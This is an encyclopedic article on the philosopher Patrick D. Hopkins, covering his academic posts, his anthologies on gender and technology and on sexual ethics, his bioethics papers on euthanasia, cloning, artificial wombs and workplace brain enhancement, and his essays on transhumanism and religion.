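# Patrick D. Hopkins: academic career and writings on technology, bioethics and transhumanism

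## Education, academic posts and teaching

Patrick D. Hopkins is a philosopher and ethicist at Millsaps College, a small Methodist-affiliated college in Jackson, Mississippi. He is also a professor of psychiatry at the University of Mississippi Medical Center. Readers in gender studies usually know him from *Sex/Machine*, a 1998 anthology about gender and technology. Others know his essays on transhumanism, the view that people may and should use technology to go beyond human biological limits. His most discussed argument is that a person would not live on through mind uploading, a proposed procedure in which technicians would scan the person's brain and run the result on a computer. Much of his other work is in bioethics, the study of the moral questions that medicine and the life sciences raise.

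Hopkins has described his field differently over time. In *Patrick Hopkins*, the first-person biography on the website of his employer, Millsaps College, he is a specialist in applied ethics and moral psychology, the study of how people actually form moral judgments and act on them. An older biography, also titled *Patrick Hopkins*, appeared on the site of Metanexus, a forum for science, philosophy and religion. It lists his specialties as ethical theory and the ethics of science, medicine and technology, and does not mention moral psychology. The difference matches a shift in his teaching, from gender and machines in the 1990s to brains and moral judgment later.

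### From the laboratory to philosophy

Hopkins took a B.A. at the University of Mississippi. His Millsaps biography lists the subject as psychology and philosophy, while his Metanexus biography lists it as experimental psychology. Both could be accurate if he studied both subjects and his work in psychology was experimental. According to both biographies, he then spent a few years doing neuroscience research before his doctorate, at a major medical school and a primate research center that he does not name.

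Hopkins told Rachel James Clevenger, who profiled him in PUPN Magazine's *Neurophilosophy at Millsaps College*, that he left laboratory work because he found the day-to-day business of science too restrictive and did not enjoy carrying out other people's projects in their laboratories. He did not object to scientific methods or findings, and still wanted to apply data from neuroscience and psychology to philosophical problems and to improve empirical research with philosophical analysis. He had entered academic life to pursue his own studies and was surprised to find that he enjoyed teaching. Hopkins gave this account long afterwards, as an established professor whom the magazine was presenting as a model of interdisciplinary work, so it may make the decision seem tidier than it was.

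Hopkins's laboratory years made him familiar with how brain research works, and he has drawn on this as a teacher and as an ethicist. Their importance is easy to overrate, though, because he lists his articles under biomedical ethics, science and technology studies, gender studies and religious studies, none of which is an experimental field.

Hopkins earned his M.A. and Ph.D. in philosophy at Washington University in St. Louis, where he began teaching. In the acknowledgments to his anthology *Sex/Machine*, Hopkins (1998) thanks the university's women's studies program and its philosophy department, for which he first created a course on gender, feminism and technology. He revised the course and taught it again at Webster University, also in St. Louis. Students told him that they had never realized how pervasive assumptions about sex and technology were in their daily lives. One noticed that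 her husband automatically took the driver's side of their car, and that she thought of hunting, but not cooking, as a technological activity. The students disliked having no single bound textbook, and the anthology grew out of the syllabus he had put together for them.

He found time to assemble the book during a postdoctoral fellowship at Bowling Green State University in Ohio. The fellowship was in applied philosophy, which addresses practical questions in fields such as law, medicine and business. By 1998, when the book came out, he was an assistant professor at Ripon College, a liberal arts college in Wisconsin.

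Hopkins must have had his Ph.D. by 1998, because he had held the postdoctoral fellowship before the anthology went to press, and postdoctoral fellows have normally finished the degree. The philosophy department at Washington University in St. Louis publishes the names of everyone who has earned its doctorate since 2000. Hopkins is not among them, which is consistent with an earlier degree.

### Millsaps College

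Hopkins joined Millsaps College in 2000. The faculty register in the college's *College Catalog 2026-2027* (2026) lists him as "Patrick Hopkins (2000)", where the bracketed year is the year of arrival. The historian Stephanie Rolph, for instance, has 2010 after her name in an earlier register, and she says on a Millsaps College page that she joined the faculty that year.

Millsaps's current register lists only two philosophers, Hopkins and Kristen Golden, who came in 1995. Hopkins chaired the department in 2023–24, according to Millsaps College's *College Catalog 2023-2024* (2024), and Golden chairs it in 2026–27. Hopkins was probably also chair before 2023, because his Metanexus biography calls him "Professor and Chair of Philosophy" and mentions only one edited book, which suggests he wrote it before his second anthology, *Sexual Ethics*, came out that year.

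Hopkins has held the Jennie Carlisle Golding Chair in Philosophy, a named professorship that does not involve running the department, since at least 2023–24. The Metanexus biography does not mention it, so he may have received it some years after he first headed the department.

In both catalogs Hopkins also runs Neurophilosophy, a dual major in philosophy and neuroscience at Millsaps College. Neurophilosophers ask what brain science can contribute to answering old philosophical questions, such as those about free choice or the nature of the mind. The program offers students a formal version of the path that Hopkins had to piece together alone. In 2023–24 he also directed Our Human Heritage, a part of the college's general curriculum that is missing from the 2026–27 list of programs. He has since taken on pre-law advising. Harvey Fiser, a professor of business law and dean of the college's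 business school, was the only pre-law contact in 2023–24 but now shares the job with Hopkins and the political scientist Eric Schmidt. Millsaps also lists Hopkins among the faculty for women's and gender studies and, on another page, for medical humanities.

Hopkins has so many titles partly because a college with two philosophers has to give each of them several roles. He regards this as an advantage. He told Clevenger that administrative divisions are more fluid at small private institutions, and that one of his classes may include students of business, English and philosophy as well as students bound for law or medical school. He wants to break down the boundaries between disciplines where they serve no purpose, while insisting on empirical and logical rigor. He said of the result, "It's not a pastiche of things. It's not a stew." In his experience, scientists and business people think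 of philosophy as fuzzy at first but change their minds once they see that it consists of logic and analysis.

PUPN Magazine's profile of Hopkins describes the work of some of his students. Anna Schwartz, who was taking his moral psychology class, was also doing independent research with him on the psychological effects of government assistance programs. Schwartz studied obesity in relation to the quality of food available to people on assistance, the distribution of poverty, and the effects of stigma. Stigma connected the project to moral psychology because it works through moral emotions such as shame and contempt. Nedah Nemati, a former student, went on to work in both neuroscience and philosophy. She said that small colleges make conversation across departments unavoidable. She also thought students had more freedom under professors who put teaching ahead of research, though she granted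 that some people would consider that emphasis a drawback. Her career is better evidence for the teaching than the profile's praise, which comes from Hopkins's colleagues and his current and former students, including Nemati.

Hopkins also teaches outside the college. Over a few years he gave more than a hundred talks to churches, Sunday schools, business organizations, healthcare associations and other local groups, including a children's museum.

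### Neuroscience and the law

Of Hopkins's courses, the one on neuroscience and law, which he has taught with Fiser, best shows how he combines his fields. It began no earlier than 2003, when Fiser came to Millsaps. The two have also written articles on neurotechnology in employment and law, and have run a study-abroad course on creativity and new product development.

Hopkins's reason for the course is that much of the law took shape in centuries when people knew little about how the brain works or how thinking develops, and science can now explain some of the behavior that the law judges. Legal systems generally assume that an adult who breaks a rule could have kept it. Neural determinism, the view that prior states of the brain fix what a person does, challenges that assumption, and Hopkins and Fiser cover it alongside the older debate about free will. They then turn to what motivates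 people to obey the law and whether irresponsibility might be something for doctors to treat.

Much of the syllabus covers tools that employers and other companies might buy. Students look at brain imaging and standardized tests of moral character as ways to screen job applicants, technologies for detecting mental states or predicting what employees and customers will do, and neuromarketing, which uses brain measurements to sell things. The hard questions here concern privacy and fairness more than free will. Applicants can decide what to tell an interviewer but have much less control over what a scan reveals. An employer who rejects someone because of a predicted fault is also penalizing them for something that has not happened.

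The course also covers drugs that might make people behave more morally. Moral improvement by technical means is a recurring theme in Hopkins's writing on transhumanism. Judging whether a drug had made someone more moral would also require some account of what goes into moral judgment and how it fails, which is his other specialty. His background includes the evolutionary and neurological mechanisms behind moral decisions, theories of how moral thinking develops, and disorders such as psychopathy, in which people may know a rule but feel little or nothing about breaking it.

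### The medical center

Hopkins is a professor of psychiatry and human behavior at the University of Mississippi Medical Center and a principal staff member of its Center for Bioethics and Medical Humanities. He has no medical degree, and most of his work at the medical center is for the bioethics center. Medical humanities is the use of subjects such as philosophy, history and literature to understand illness and medical care.

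The connection began on an institutional review board, a committee that must approve research on human subjects before it can start. Ralph Didlake, the medical center's chief academic officer and director of the bioethics center at the time of the magazine profile, had served on the board with Hopkins at least ten years earlier. Didlake remembered the work as thankless and onerous, but said Hopkins made it interesting by noticing a point in some arcane study so obvious that Didlake could not understand how he had missed it. A philosopher's training is useful on such a board because a scientifically sound protocol can still rest on an unexamined assumption about what the subjects have agreed to or what counts as harm. Hopkins also had experience of laboratory research.

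Didlake later brought Hopkins in as a consultant and outside teacher for the medical center's students. The center once sent him a student accused of crossing an ethical boundary. Hopkins worked with the student and also made recommendations to the department, because he had noticed features of its structure and management that were relevant to the problem. He considered the setting as well as the student, as a moral psychologist might, since circumstances do a lot to shape what people do, whereas ethics training often treats misconduct as a defect in one person.

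Hopkins and Didlake's larger project at the center is to make the medical humanities "more empirical, experimental, and evidence-based", in the magazine's words. Didlake explained the need for this by distinguishing disease, which the doctor diagnoses, from illness, which is how the patient lives through it. Two people with the same diagnosis may have very different illnesses, so a clinician who attends only to the disease misses part of what has gone wrong. But laboratory tests do not show the patient's experience, and Hopkins describes the open question as how the humanities fit into a "clinical, science-y setting".

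## Edited books and applied ethics

Hopkins has worked on three anthologies, all about sex or gender, and has written articles on euthanasia, cloning, abortion and brain technology. In several of these, he examines a view that people hold because they think something is natural, and asks what happens to that view once technology can change that thing.

The earliest book is *Rethinking Masculinity*, a collection of essays by philosophers on what it means to be a man. May and Strikwerda (1992) edited the first edition and credited Hopkins with assisting them. May, Strikwerda and Hopkins (1996) edited the second, to which Hopkins also contributed. Larry May was a professor at Washington University in St. Louis, where Hopkins was studying. The publisher's note on the editors still describes Hopkins as a doctoral candidate, so he probably finished his Ph.D. between 1996 and 1998. The editors rearranged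 the second edition into pairs of contrasting essays on subjects such as fatherhood, pornography, violence and research on sex differences in the brain. Hopkins often placed opposing views side by side in his later anthologies too.

### *Sex/Machine*

Hopkins edited the anthology *Sex/Machine* alone, starting from his course syllabus. Its copyright page is dated 1998, but Indiana University Press dates the paperback June 1999 and Hopkins's college profile also lists 1999, so both dates refer to the same book. It is now free to read online in a collection of open-access books on gender and sexuality.

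The anthology has 27 readings in six parts. In Part I, which is mostly history, the historian Ruth Schwartz Cowan argues that washing machines and other appliances changed housework without simply reducing it, because standards of cleanliness rose and households lost their hired help. Virginia Scharff describes how early car makers and sellers linked gasoline cars with men and electric cars with women. This made men less likely to buy an electric car for themselves, which contributed to the electric car's decline.

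Parts II and III are about reproduction. Part II covers methods already in use, such as sperm donation, surrogacy and choosing a baby's sex. Part III covers fetuses and embryos outside a woman's body. It includes articles on male pregnancy and artificial wombs, as well as the Tennessee Supreme Court's opinion in *Davis v. Davis*, in which a divorcing couple fought over frozen embryos. Hopkins was struck that the usual legal reasoning about abortion gave little help in the case, since nobody was pregnant.

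Part IV is about altering bodies through cosmetic surgery, operations on intersex infants and sex reassignment. Hopkins includes Janice Raymond's attack on transsexual women who call themselves lesbian feminists and follows it with Sandy Stone's reply. Part V is about computers and online identity. Part VI is about cyborgs, beings that are part organism and part machine, and opens with Donna Haraway's "A Cyborg Manifesto", which treats the cyborg as a model for feminists.

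In his introduction, Hopkins explains that he mostly studies new technologies entering existing gender systems, rather than the reverse, because people can buy a new machine but not a new set of ideas about men and women. He then distinguishes four ways in which technology and gender interact.

One is the association of men with technology and women with nature in Western cultures, which leads people to count the spears of male hunters as great inventions and overlook the technology in gathering, cooking and sewing. Hopkins also criticizes feminists who keep this division and merely reverse the values, treating technology as male and bad and nature as female and good.

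Technology can also reinforce a gender system. If a community expects women to leave home only for church, a husband may refuse his wife the family car because he sees no reason for her to drive. In other cases technology subverts the system. Women often have the job of carrying water from a well, but nobody thinks of turning on a faucet as women's work. Hopkins adds that women will probably still do the washing and cooking that require the water, so the change is smaller than it looks.

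Finally, technology can alter sex and gender themselves. Cloning combined with gestation outside the body would let people reproduce without two sexes or a pregnancy. Hopkins expects such changes to cause the most anxiety because they affect bodily facts on which people have based their identities. They also produce odd alliances, as when religious conservatives and radical feminists oppose the same reproductive technologies.

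### Does "biological" mean "fixed"?

The most ambitious part of the introduction concerns a dispute in gender studies. Essentialists hold that some objective property, usually a biological one, makes a person a man or a woman. Social constructionists hold that these categories are products of culture, which vary between societies and over time. Hopkins says that he is simplifying both positions, and he finds fault with both. Essentialists neglect how much the categories vary, while constructionists treat people as if they were pure minds without evolved bodies. His main argument, however, does not depend on which side is right:

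1. Essentialists believe that differences between the sexes are biological, and infer that attempts to remove them will fail.
2. Social constructionists believe that the differences are cultural, and infer that education and legal reform can change them.
3. Both inferences rely on the assumption that whatever is biological is fixed.
4. Technology increasingly allows people to change their biology, so that assumption is failing.
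5. Sex and gender are therefore open to change even if the essentialists are right about where they come from.

This is a good argument against the essentialists' inference, because a trait's biological origin does not prove that it cannot be changed. Short-sightedness, for example, is biological, and glasses correct it. But essentialists also believe that some sex differences are valuable and that trying to remove them does harm. Showing that technology could remove these differences does not answer that objection.

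The third step is doubtful as a claim about constructionists. Someone who argues that people can change a difference because it is cultural needs to assume that culture is changeable, not that biology is fixed. Even that assumption is not obviously true, since some customs have lasted for centuries, while doctors can alter a patient's hormone levels in weeks. Hopkins is more convincing if he means that constructionists had a political reason to deny biological differences, because they feared that such differences would be permanent. Technology does weaken that reason.

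His conclusion is also too strong. Hopkins writes that the categories of sex and gender, whatever their basis, are "as open to change and difference" as constructionists take them to be. In 1998 doctors could help a woman have a baby after menopause and change many of a patient's sexual characteristics. These treatments showed that some biological limits can be overcome, but not that every difference in thought or personality could be. Moving a person from one category to another is also different from changing the categories. Physicists can turn one chemical element into another, but the elements are still natural kinds.

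The argument shifts part of the debate from what people can change to what they should change. Hopkins ends the introduction with such questions, including whether biological sex is "a moral obligation". He does not answer them there, but he writes with evident excitement about people taking control of their bodies and identities.

Page 9 of the book also contains an early reference to mind uploading. Hopkins lists "artificial intelligence uploading" with genetic engineering, cybernetic implants and nanotechnology as speculative ways to reach a life without gender, and perhaps a posthuman one. He considers only what such a change might do to gender, not whether a person would survive uploading, which became the central question in his later writing on the subject.

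### *Sexual Ethics* and *Un/Natural*

Hopkins's next anthology, *Sexual Ethics*, had a similar origin. In the late 2000s he decided to teach a course on sexual ethics and looked for a textbook like those on medical or business ethics. He writes there that he found books on the philosophy of sex, religious guides, works of feminist theory and collections on single topics such as harassment law, but no general applied textbook. He assembled his own reader and later turned it into the anthology, which is dated 2023, although the bookseller Schweitzer gives its publication date as November 27, 2022.

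The book has a long introductory chapter by Hopkins and 51 further chapters, which he groups first under broad concepts, such as consent or marriage, and then under practical questions, such as how the law should define rape. The opening chapter has 45 cases for students to decide, nearly all based on real events. It also draws on experimental research into how people define sex and how emotion affects their judgments about it, an interest that is much less visible in *Sex/Machine*. Hopkins insists that the definitions matter because a court's definition of sex can determine whether a rape has occurred and whether someone goes to prison.

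Hopkins chose topics either because the public was arguing about them or because they raised a basic conceptual problem. He included same-sex marriage for the first reason and the treatment of intersex infants, though the condition is rare, for the second. He left out interracial marriage, despite its historical importance, because it now causes little public outcry.

Pairing opposing articles can make the two sides of a dispute look equally well supported when they are not. Hopkins partly guards against this in the chapters on attempts to change sexual orientation. He reprints the abstract of Robert Spitzer's 2003 study, whose participants reported such a change, alongside Spitzer's later reassessment and a position statement from an American Psychiatric Association committee. Because the book took so long to reach print, parts of it are out of date. Students still read the question "Should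 we legalize gay marriage?" and a 2013 Supreme Court ruling, although the Court extended same-sex marriage to the whole United States in 2015.

Hopkins also announced a book on nature and culture, *Un/Natural*, which seems never to have been published. Millsaps College's current profile credits him with two edited books, *Sexual Ethics* and *Sex/Machine*, but it also omits *Rethinking Masculinity*, so the absence of *Un/Natural* is not conclusive. Nature and culture is a recurring subject in his articles on bioethics.

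### Machines at the end of life

People commonly call euthanasia active when a doctor gives a patient a lethal injection, and passive when a doctor lets the patient die, for example by switching off a ventilator. In *Why Does Removing Machines Count as “Passive” Euthanasia?* (1997), Hopkins asks why switching off a machine counts as passive when somebody acts and the patient dies. He answers that people think of the body as natural and the machine as artificial, so once the doctor has removed the machine, nature seems to take its course and nobody seems guilty.

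Hopkins replies that this reasoning relies on old and vague ideas about nature and artifice. He would look instead at what a particular machine does for a particular body. A ventilator, for instance, does some of the work of breathing. Anyone who would call it killing to stop a patient's own breathing needs a reason to judge turning off the ventilator differently, and the fact that the ventilator was manufactured is a weak one.

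The philosopher James Rachels had already attacked the distinction on other grounds in *Active and Passive Euthanasia*, arguing that the difference between killing and letting die has no moral importance in itself and that active euthanasia is often the more humane choice. Hopkins's question matters even to people who disagree with Rachels, because if killing is worse than letting die, doctors have even more reason to know which they are doing when they switch off a machine.

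Defenders of the usual view can answer Hopkins without appealing to nature. They can say that the disease causes the death and the doctor only withdraws the help that was holding it back, or that patients have a right to refuse treatment, including treatment by machine. The appeal to consent is the stronger reply because it explains why a doctor may switch off a ventilator at the patient's request, while an heir who switches it off without consent commits murder. But defenders who rely on consent concede much of what Hopkins wanted to show, because they no longer justify the act by the artificiality of the machine.

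### Cloning in the news

In 1997 scientists announced the birth of Dolly the sheep, the first mammal cloned from an adult cell. Hopkins published *How Popular Media Represent Cloning as an Ethical Problem* in 1998. He argues that most Americans learned what to fear about cloning before they learned what it was. Journalists concentrated on three connected worries: that clones would lack individuality, that anyone who wanted a clone must have a disturbed motive, and that scientists were out of control. He believes the coverage both revealed and helped create the public's fears.

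One objection is that the fears predate the coverage. The New Atlantis' *Ethics, Recent Developments, and the Case for Action*, which argues against cloning to create children, quotes the bioethicist Daniel Callahan's remark that every argument in the post-Dolly debate had already been discussed in the 1970s. The journal also traces Americans' opposition to deeper sources that they find hard to put into words. This evidence weakens any claim that reporters invented the debate, but it does less damage to Hopkins's actual claim, because an argument can circulate among bioethicists for decades before most newspaper readers hear of it.

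The Scientist's *Invasion of the clones* reports that novels and films after Dolly came to portray clones mostly positively, while the media debate about human cloning stayed negative and focused on birth defects and psychological damage. The sympathetic stories evidently did little to change the tone of the news. Birth defects are a medical risk and do not fit easily under any of the three worries Hopkins identified.

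### Artificial wombs and abortion

In *Sex/Machine* Hopkins had mentioned that some feminists hoped machines might one day carry pregnancies and so end the conflict over abortion. He returned to the idea ten years later in *Can Technology Fix the Abortion Problem?* (2008). If doctors could remove a fetus unharmed and move it to another woman, frozen storage or an artificial womb, opponents of abortion and supporters of abortion rights would each get the minimum they seem to demand, since the fetus would not die and the woman could end her pregnancy and control her own body.

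Some people would still object, because they do not want a genetic child in the world whom they are not raising. They claim a right to have the fetus destroyed as well as removed. Hopkins uses their objection to ask how far reproductive autonomy extends. Artificial wombs would force people to decide whether the right to an abortion is a right to end a pregnancy or a right to prevent a child from existing, which they do not have to decide as long as removing a fetus kills it.

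*Ectogestation and the Good Samaritan Argument* sets out an argument for a legal ban on abortions that kill the fetus. The argument is that if doctors can transfer the fetus safely and without violating the woman's bodily autonomy, she has no moral right to its death, so the law should forbid her to bring it about. The paper calls this a bad argument, "though it is not obviously bad". One weak point is the move from morality to law, because people have no moral right to break a promise for fun, but few would want the police to stop them.

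The proposed fix also depends on the transfer being harmless to the woman. If it required major surgery when an abortion would have required a few pills, a ban would still impose a serious burden on her body. Not every woman would choose a transfer if the law left her free to decide. Adoption already allows women to avoid raising a child, yet many with unwanted pregnancies still have abortions. Some want to avoid pregnancy itself, which a transfer would achieve, but others do not want to have a child at all.

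### Altering employees' brains

Hopkins wrote *This Position Requires Some Alteration of Your Brain* (2017) with Harvey Fiser, with whom he taught neuroscience and law. They imagine three versions of a job interview at an accounting firm. In one, the firm forbids the applicant, Alice, to use drugs or brain stimulation to improve her performance. In another, it requires her to use them. In the third, Alice raises the subject herself and offers her regular use of enhancers as a reason to hire her.

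Hopkins and Fiser divide the possible techniques by what they do. Some only observe the brain, as when an employer scans applicants for signs of a good memory. Others strengthen or weaken an existing ability. A firm might, for example, want a manager who has to dismiss people to feel less empathy for a while. The most radical techniques would create abilities that nobody has now, or remove the need for existing arrangements. For example, a company would not need confidentiality clauses if it could stop negotiators from forming memories of secret talks.

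The authors then compare five policies, which differ in what they allow employers and employees to do:

| Employers | Employees | Main concern |
|---|---|---|
| May not require or use the techniques | May not use them | Limits people's freedom to improve themselves |
| May not require or consider them | May use them | Encourages secret competition and makes unenhanced workers look like poor performers |
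| May scan applicants | May not alter themselves | Gives employers an advantage at the expense of privacy |
| May use them and consider the results | May use them | Raises expectations for everyone, or leads to prejudice against enhanced workers |
| May require use and disclosure | May have to comply | Coerces workers |

Hopkins and Fiser do not recommend one of these, but they show how far existing American law would already let employers go. An employer generally decides what a job requires and need not hire anyone who cannot do it. A company could therefore set a standard of alertness or memory that no ordinary person can meet, without mentioning drugs. If enough people enhanced themselves, an unenhanced worker might count as disabled. The employer might then have to offer the enhancement as a reasonable accommodation, the kind of adjustment the law requires for disabled employees.

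The paper is more partisan about where the pressure to enhance comes from. Hopkins and Fiser think critics are too quick to picture greedy companies forcing drugs on reluctant workers. Many people already seek out such drugs, and students who grew up with the stimulant Adderall might offer to take it as a condition of a job. But Hopkins and Fiser also cite research in which people on Adderall believed they were performing better when they were not, so workers' enthusiasm for a drug is poor evidence that it helps them. Most of the other effects they list, such as improved lying after electrical brain stimulation, come from individual laboratory studies and may not occur in an office.

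Voluntary use can also put pressure on people who would rather abstain. If Alice's colleagues all take a drug that lets them work longer hours, she may have to take it to keep her job, even though her employer doesn't require it. Hopkins and Fiser recognize this danger when they worry about competition and rising standards. They note that an employee who dislikes the terms may quit, although this could leave her in a difficult position. Quitting would help her only if other employers in her field did not expect the same.

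## Transhumanism, religion and the case for enhancement

Hopkins mentioned uploading only in passing in 1998, but by 2003 he was speaking at conferences on transhumanism. That June he gave a talk at Yale University called "Barbie Bodies, Bacon Bodies, Plato Bodies, Nietzsche Bodies", about different visions of how people should use biotechnology to change their bodies. He later cited the talk for its contrast between Nietzschean transhumanism, whose main goal is power, and Platonic transhumanism, whose goal is some ultimate good. He had also begun writing about religion and biotechnology, arguing in a 2002 article that religious criticisms of cloning and genetic engineering backfire.

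Hopkins (2005), in *Transcending the Animal*, examines how far transhumanism resembles religion and argues that both begin in disappointment with ordinary human life. He first presented the paper on August 5, 2004, at a World Transhumanist Association symposium on faith, transhumanism and hope at the University of Toronto. He told the audience that transhumanists had a good deal in common with religious believers, while Campbell and Walker (2005), in *Religion and Transhumanism*, recall that several transhumanists used the open discussion to ask how they could manipulate religious people into overcoming their ignorance.

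### The animal account

Hopkins starts from what he calls the animal account, the view that humans are clever, mortal animals and nothing more. On this view, people differ from other animals only in degree, evolution has no purpose, and nobody has a soul. He assembled it from biology and secular humanism, the outlook of people who seek a good life without religion. He concedes that many people do not hold the view this starkly, but his argument requires only that people react to it. He says in a note that "animal" here means the mindless brute of tradition, which he considers a gross misrepresentation of many real animals.

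Hopkins thinks only a small minority of people have ever been satisfied with the animal account. The rest find it disappointing, and they cope with it, hope it is false, or work for transcendence, by which he loosely means getting beyond an animal's limited knowledge, awareness, lifespan and control. A Christian who works for transcendence typically believes that the animal account is false because humans already have immortal souls, and tries to make sure that eternal life goes well. A transhumanist thinks the account is broadly true and tries to change humans so that it no longer is.

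| Response | Is the animal account true? | Is such a life enough? | What the person does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction | Yes | Yes | Lives well within a limited span |
| Coping | Yes | No | Learns to live with the disappointment |
| Hoping | Perhaps | No | Stays open to there being something more |
| Working, as a believer | No | No | Prepares for a life beyond this one |
| Working, as a transhumanist | Yes, so far | No | Uses technology to change the body |

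Transhumanists therefore agree with secular humanists about the facts, but Hopkins places them nearer to believers because transhumanists and believers both want to be more than animals and act on that wish. He recalls a well-known minister who was asked in an interview why he believed in God and replied that "the alternative is too horrible to imagine". Many secular humanists would sneer at that, Hopkins says, but even a secular transhumanist would understand it.

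Hopkins's scheme makes satisfied humanists look more passive than most of them are. A humanist can accept mortality and still want cures for cancer and dementia, and it is unclear when wanting a longer life becomes wanting transcendence. A transhumanist also doesn't have to be unhappy about being human. The philosopher Walker, in a section of his introduction with Campbell, connects transhumanism with perfectionism, the view that people have a duty to develop excellence in their lives. Someone could want a better memory for the same reason that others go to college, without finding an unimproved life contemptible. Hopkins's account fits transhumanists who dread death better than it fits those who simply like improvement.

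### Low and high transhumanism

Hopkins developed the contrast from the Yale talk into a distinction between low and high transhumanism. Low transhumanists want to magnify familiar human powers, for example by becoming stronger or living longer. High transhumanists want these things too, but as a means to knowledge, enlightenment and moral perfection. In an undated essay for Metanexus, *Toward a Transhumanist Theology*, Hopkins compares the low ideal to the Greek gods, who had superhuman bodies but recognizably human emotions and goals. He suggests that the low ideal may not be true transhumanism, since there is so little "trans" in it.

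Hopkins says that religion, like transhumanism, has low and high versions. Some believers seek union with God or Nirvana, while others seem to want little more than to live forever in a pleasant city with streets of gold. This distinction makes his comparison fairer to both sides but also limits it, because if low transhumanists hardly seek transcendence, only the high ones closely resemble the believers he has in mind.

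Hopkins plainly prefers the high version, but not everyone will. Low transhumanists want to end death, sickness and pain, and someone whose parent is dying of dementia could reasonably find those goals more urgent than enlightenment. The high goals are also vague. Hopkins thinks they are high largely for that reason, since present human minds can barely conceive of moral perfection. But without a description of the goal, nobody can tell whether a particular change to the brain has brought it closer. People who altered their own moral sense by mistake would have to use that altered sense to judge the result.

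### A God made by technology

In the Metanexus essay, Hopkins tries to build a theology on high transhumanism. The essay dates from 2005 or later, since he quotes inventor Ray Kurzweil's *The Singularity Is Near*, published that year. He means "theology" literally. The God he describes is a conscious person who wants to save the universe and eliminate evil. This God does not exist yet, but Hopkins thinks people might eventually bring it about by transforming themselves and the world. He takes an idea from each of three earlier thinkers.

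The nineteenth-century German philosopher Ludwig Feuerbach held that God is a projection of human ideals. In his view, people value love and wisdom, imagine them without limits, and attribute them to a being outside themselves. He believed that science could lengthen life but would never satisfy the wish for immortality. Hopkins replies that technology might satisfy that wish, so transhumanists can project the same ideals onto their own future selves.

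The second thinker, the British philosopher Alfred North Whitehead, saw the universe as an unfinished process of creation. On Hopkins's reading, Whitehead's God begins as an unconscious urge toward complexity and has another side that takes shape as the universe develops, partly through the decisions of thinking beings. Hopkins takes from this the idea that God could be a result of the universe instead of its cause.

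Pierre Teilhard de Chardin, a Jesuit priest and paleontologist, believed that evolution was heading for an "Omega Point" at which all consciousness would join together, and that humans were now continuing what nature had begun by artificial means, including technology. He also wanted to replace natural selection with a noble form of eugenics. Hopkins counts this among the views that make Teilhard appealing to transhumanists and does not discuss the history of eugenics.

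Hopkins does not fully agree with any of them. He rejects Teilhard's belief that progress is built into evolution, so he thinks the arrival of God would depend on human choices. He also thinks much of what has happened in nature is horrible and should not be preserved, whereas Whitehead's system might preserve it. He sees a possible solution to the problem of evil, the question of why a good and all-powerful God allows suffering. On this view, evil exists because there was no God at first to prevent it.

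That answer clears God of blame but does nothing for the people who have already suffered and died, unless the future God can somehow restore them. A larger gap in the argument is that Hopkins does not show that anyone could carry out the idea, only that it has precedents and does not require the supernatural. Once he gives up Teilhard's built-in progress, he also loses the assurance that the result would be good, since people could build something immensely powerful that reflected their mistakes as well as their ideals.

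His claim that this would be a truly religious endeavor is also slightly too strong. The essay defines religion as believing in the superhuman agency of a God and wanting to connect with that God. Someone who thinks God does not yet exist can hope for such agency and work toward it, but cannot believe it already exists.

### Is transhumanism a religion?

The theology is an optional addition to transhumanism. Hopkins had argued in 2005 that transhumanism is not itself a religion, in response to the journalist Brian Alexander, who had called it one largely because its enthusiasts talk about immortality and transcendence. Hopkins replied that people also talk about the high priests of rock and roll. He argued that if passion were enough to make a religion, we could not intelligently distinguish being a Christian from being a Red Sox fan.

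He then tries stricter definitions of religion. If a religion requires belief in an ever-living God who rules the universe, transhumanism is not one, although individual transhumanists may be religious. If a religion must answer the meaning of life, transhumanism does not qualify either, because people can have a longer life and a better brain without knowing what to live for. Even a posthuman, he says, could be "bored, depressed, or awash in angst". He can call transhumanism religious only under a broader definition, in which religion is people's relation to whatever they regard as holy, and then only for people who use technology to seek the holy as others use prayer. He concludes that transhumanism is best understood as a cultural movement for the liberty to enhance oneself.

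Hava Tirosh-Samuelson, an intellectual historian, takes the opposite view and calls transhumanism a secular faith. According to *Transhumanist Religious Experience* (Horváth and Lovász, 2026), she argues that transhumanists have kept the Western religious story of salvation and the end of the present world, but with human effort in place of God. She also stresses that the biologist Julian Huxley, whom she credits with coining the word "transhumanism" in 1957, wanted a "religion without revelation". *Transhumanism* (Sherbert, 2024) similarly describes the movement as Christian ideology surviving in secular, scientific form.

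The Red Sox comparison does not answer this argument, because baseball fans have no doctrine of salvation. Hopkins also supplies some of the evidence for the argument. He compares the Singularity, a predicted leap to intelligence beyond human understanding, to the rapture, and cryonics, the freezing of dead people in the hope of reviving them, to life after death. He compares uploading to heaven, though he later accused its defenders of tacitly assuming a soul. His claim that transhumanists offer no ultimate answers is also doubtful in some cases. Kurzweil, for example, predicts that the whole universe will become conscious, which is at least an answer to where everything is going.

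The argument from ancestry is weaker, since religious origins don't make something religious now. Many universities began as religious foundations, but their physics departments do secular work. Horváth and Lovász also object that Tirosh-Samuelson treats a varied movement as uniform, since many transhumanists want gradual improvements and expect no end of history. They cite the scholar Boris Rähme, who regards transhumanism as a secular ideology because most transhumanists say nothing about the supernatural.

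Horváth and Lovász prefer the psychologist and philosopher William James's definition of religion as the feelings, acts and experiences of individuals in relation to whatever they consider divine. James thought that mystical experiences were hard to put into words, seemed to reveal a truth, soon passed, and came over people as if from outside. Horváth and Lovász find something similar in a Mormon transhumanist's recollection of feeling gratitude and love for the machines that had saved mother and son after complications in childbirth.

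That person was already religious, so the example fits Hopkins's view that believers can adopt technology for religious reasons. James's definition also applies to experiences rather than movements. James believed that inhaling nitrous oxide had taught him a metaphysical truth, but this does not make anesthesia a religion. Horváth and Lovász conclude only that transhumanism can function as a religion insofar as it produces such experiences, which is close to what Hopkins had said.

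The dispute is over whether a religion is defined by what its members believe about gods and ultimate meaning, by what their beliefs do for them, or by what they experience. Hopkins and Rähme use the first definition, Tirosh-Samuelson the second, and Horváth and Lovász the third. Hopkins is right about the movement as a whole, because someone can support enhancement without holding any view about the destiny of the universe. Tirosh-Samuelson describes Kurzweil and people who share his expectations well.

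### Nature as a standard

Hopkins expected transhumanists to conflict with religious groups despite sharing some of their goals. Christians and transhumanists both hope for immortality, greater knowledge and an end to suffering. Buddhists have less in common with transhumanists, because they try to extinguish desires that transhumanists want to satisfy. The main disagreement is about method. Believers rely on faith, obedience and practices such as meditation, and many will regard using technology for the same purpose as pride, like the building of the Tower of Babel. The theologian Friedrich Schleiermacher defined religious feeling as a feeling of absolute dependence, whereas transhumanists do not want to feel dependent on anybody.

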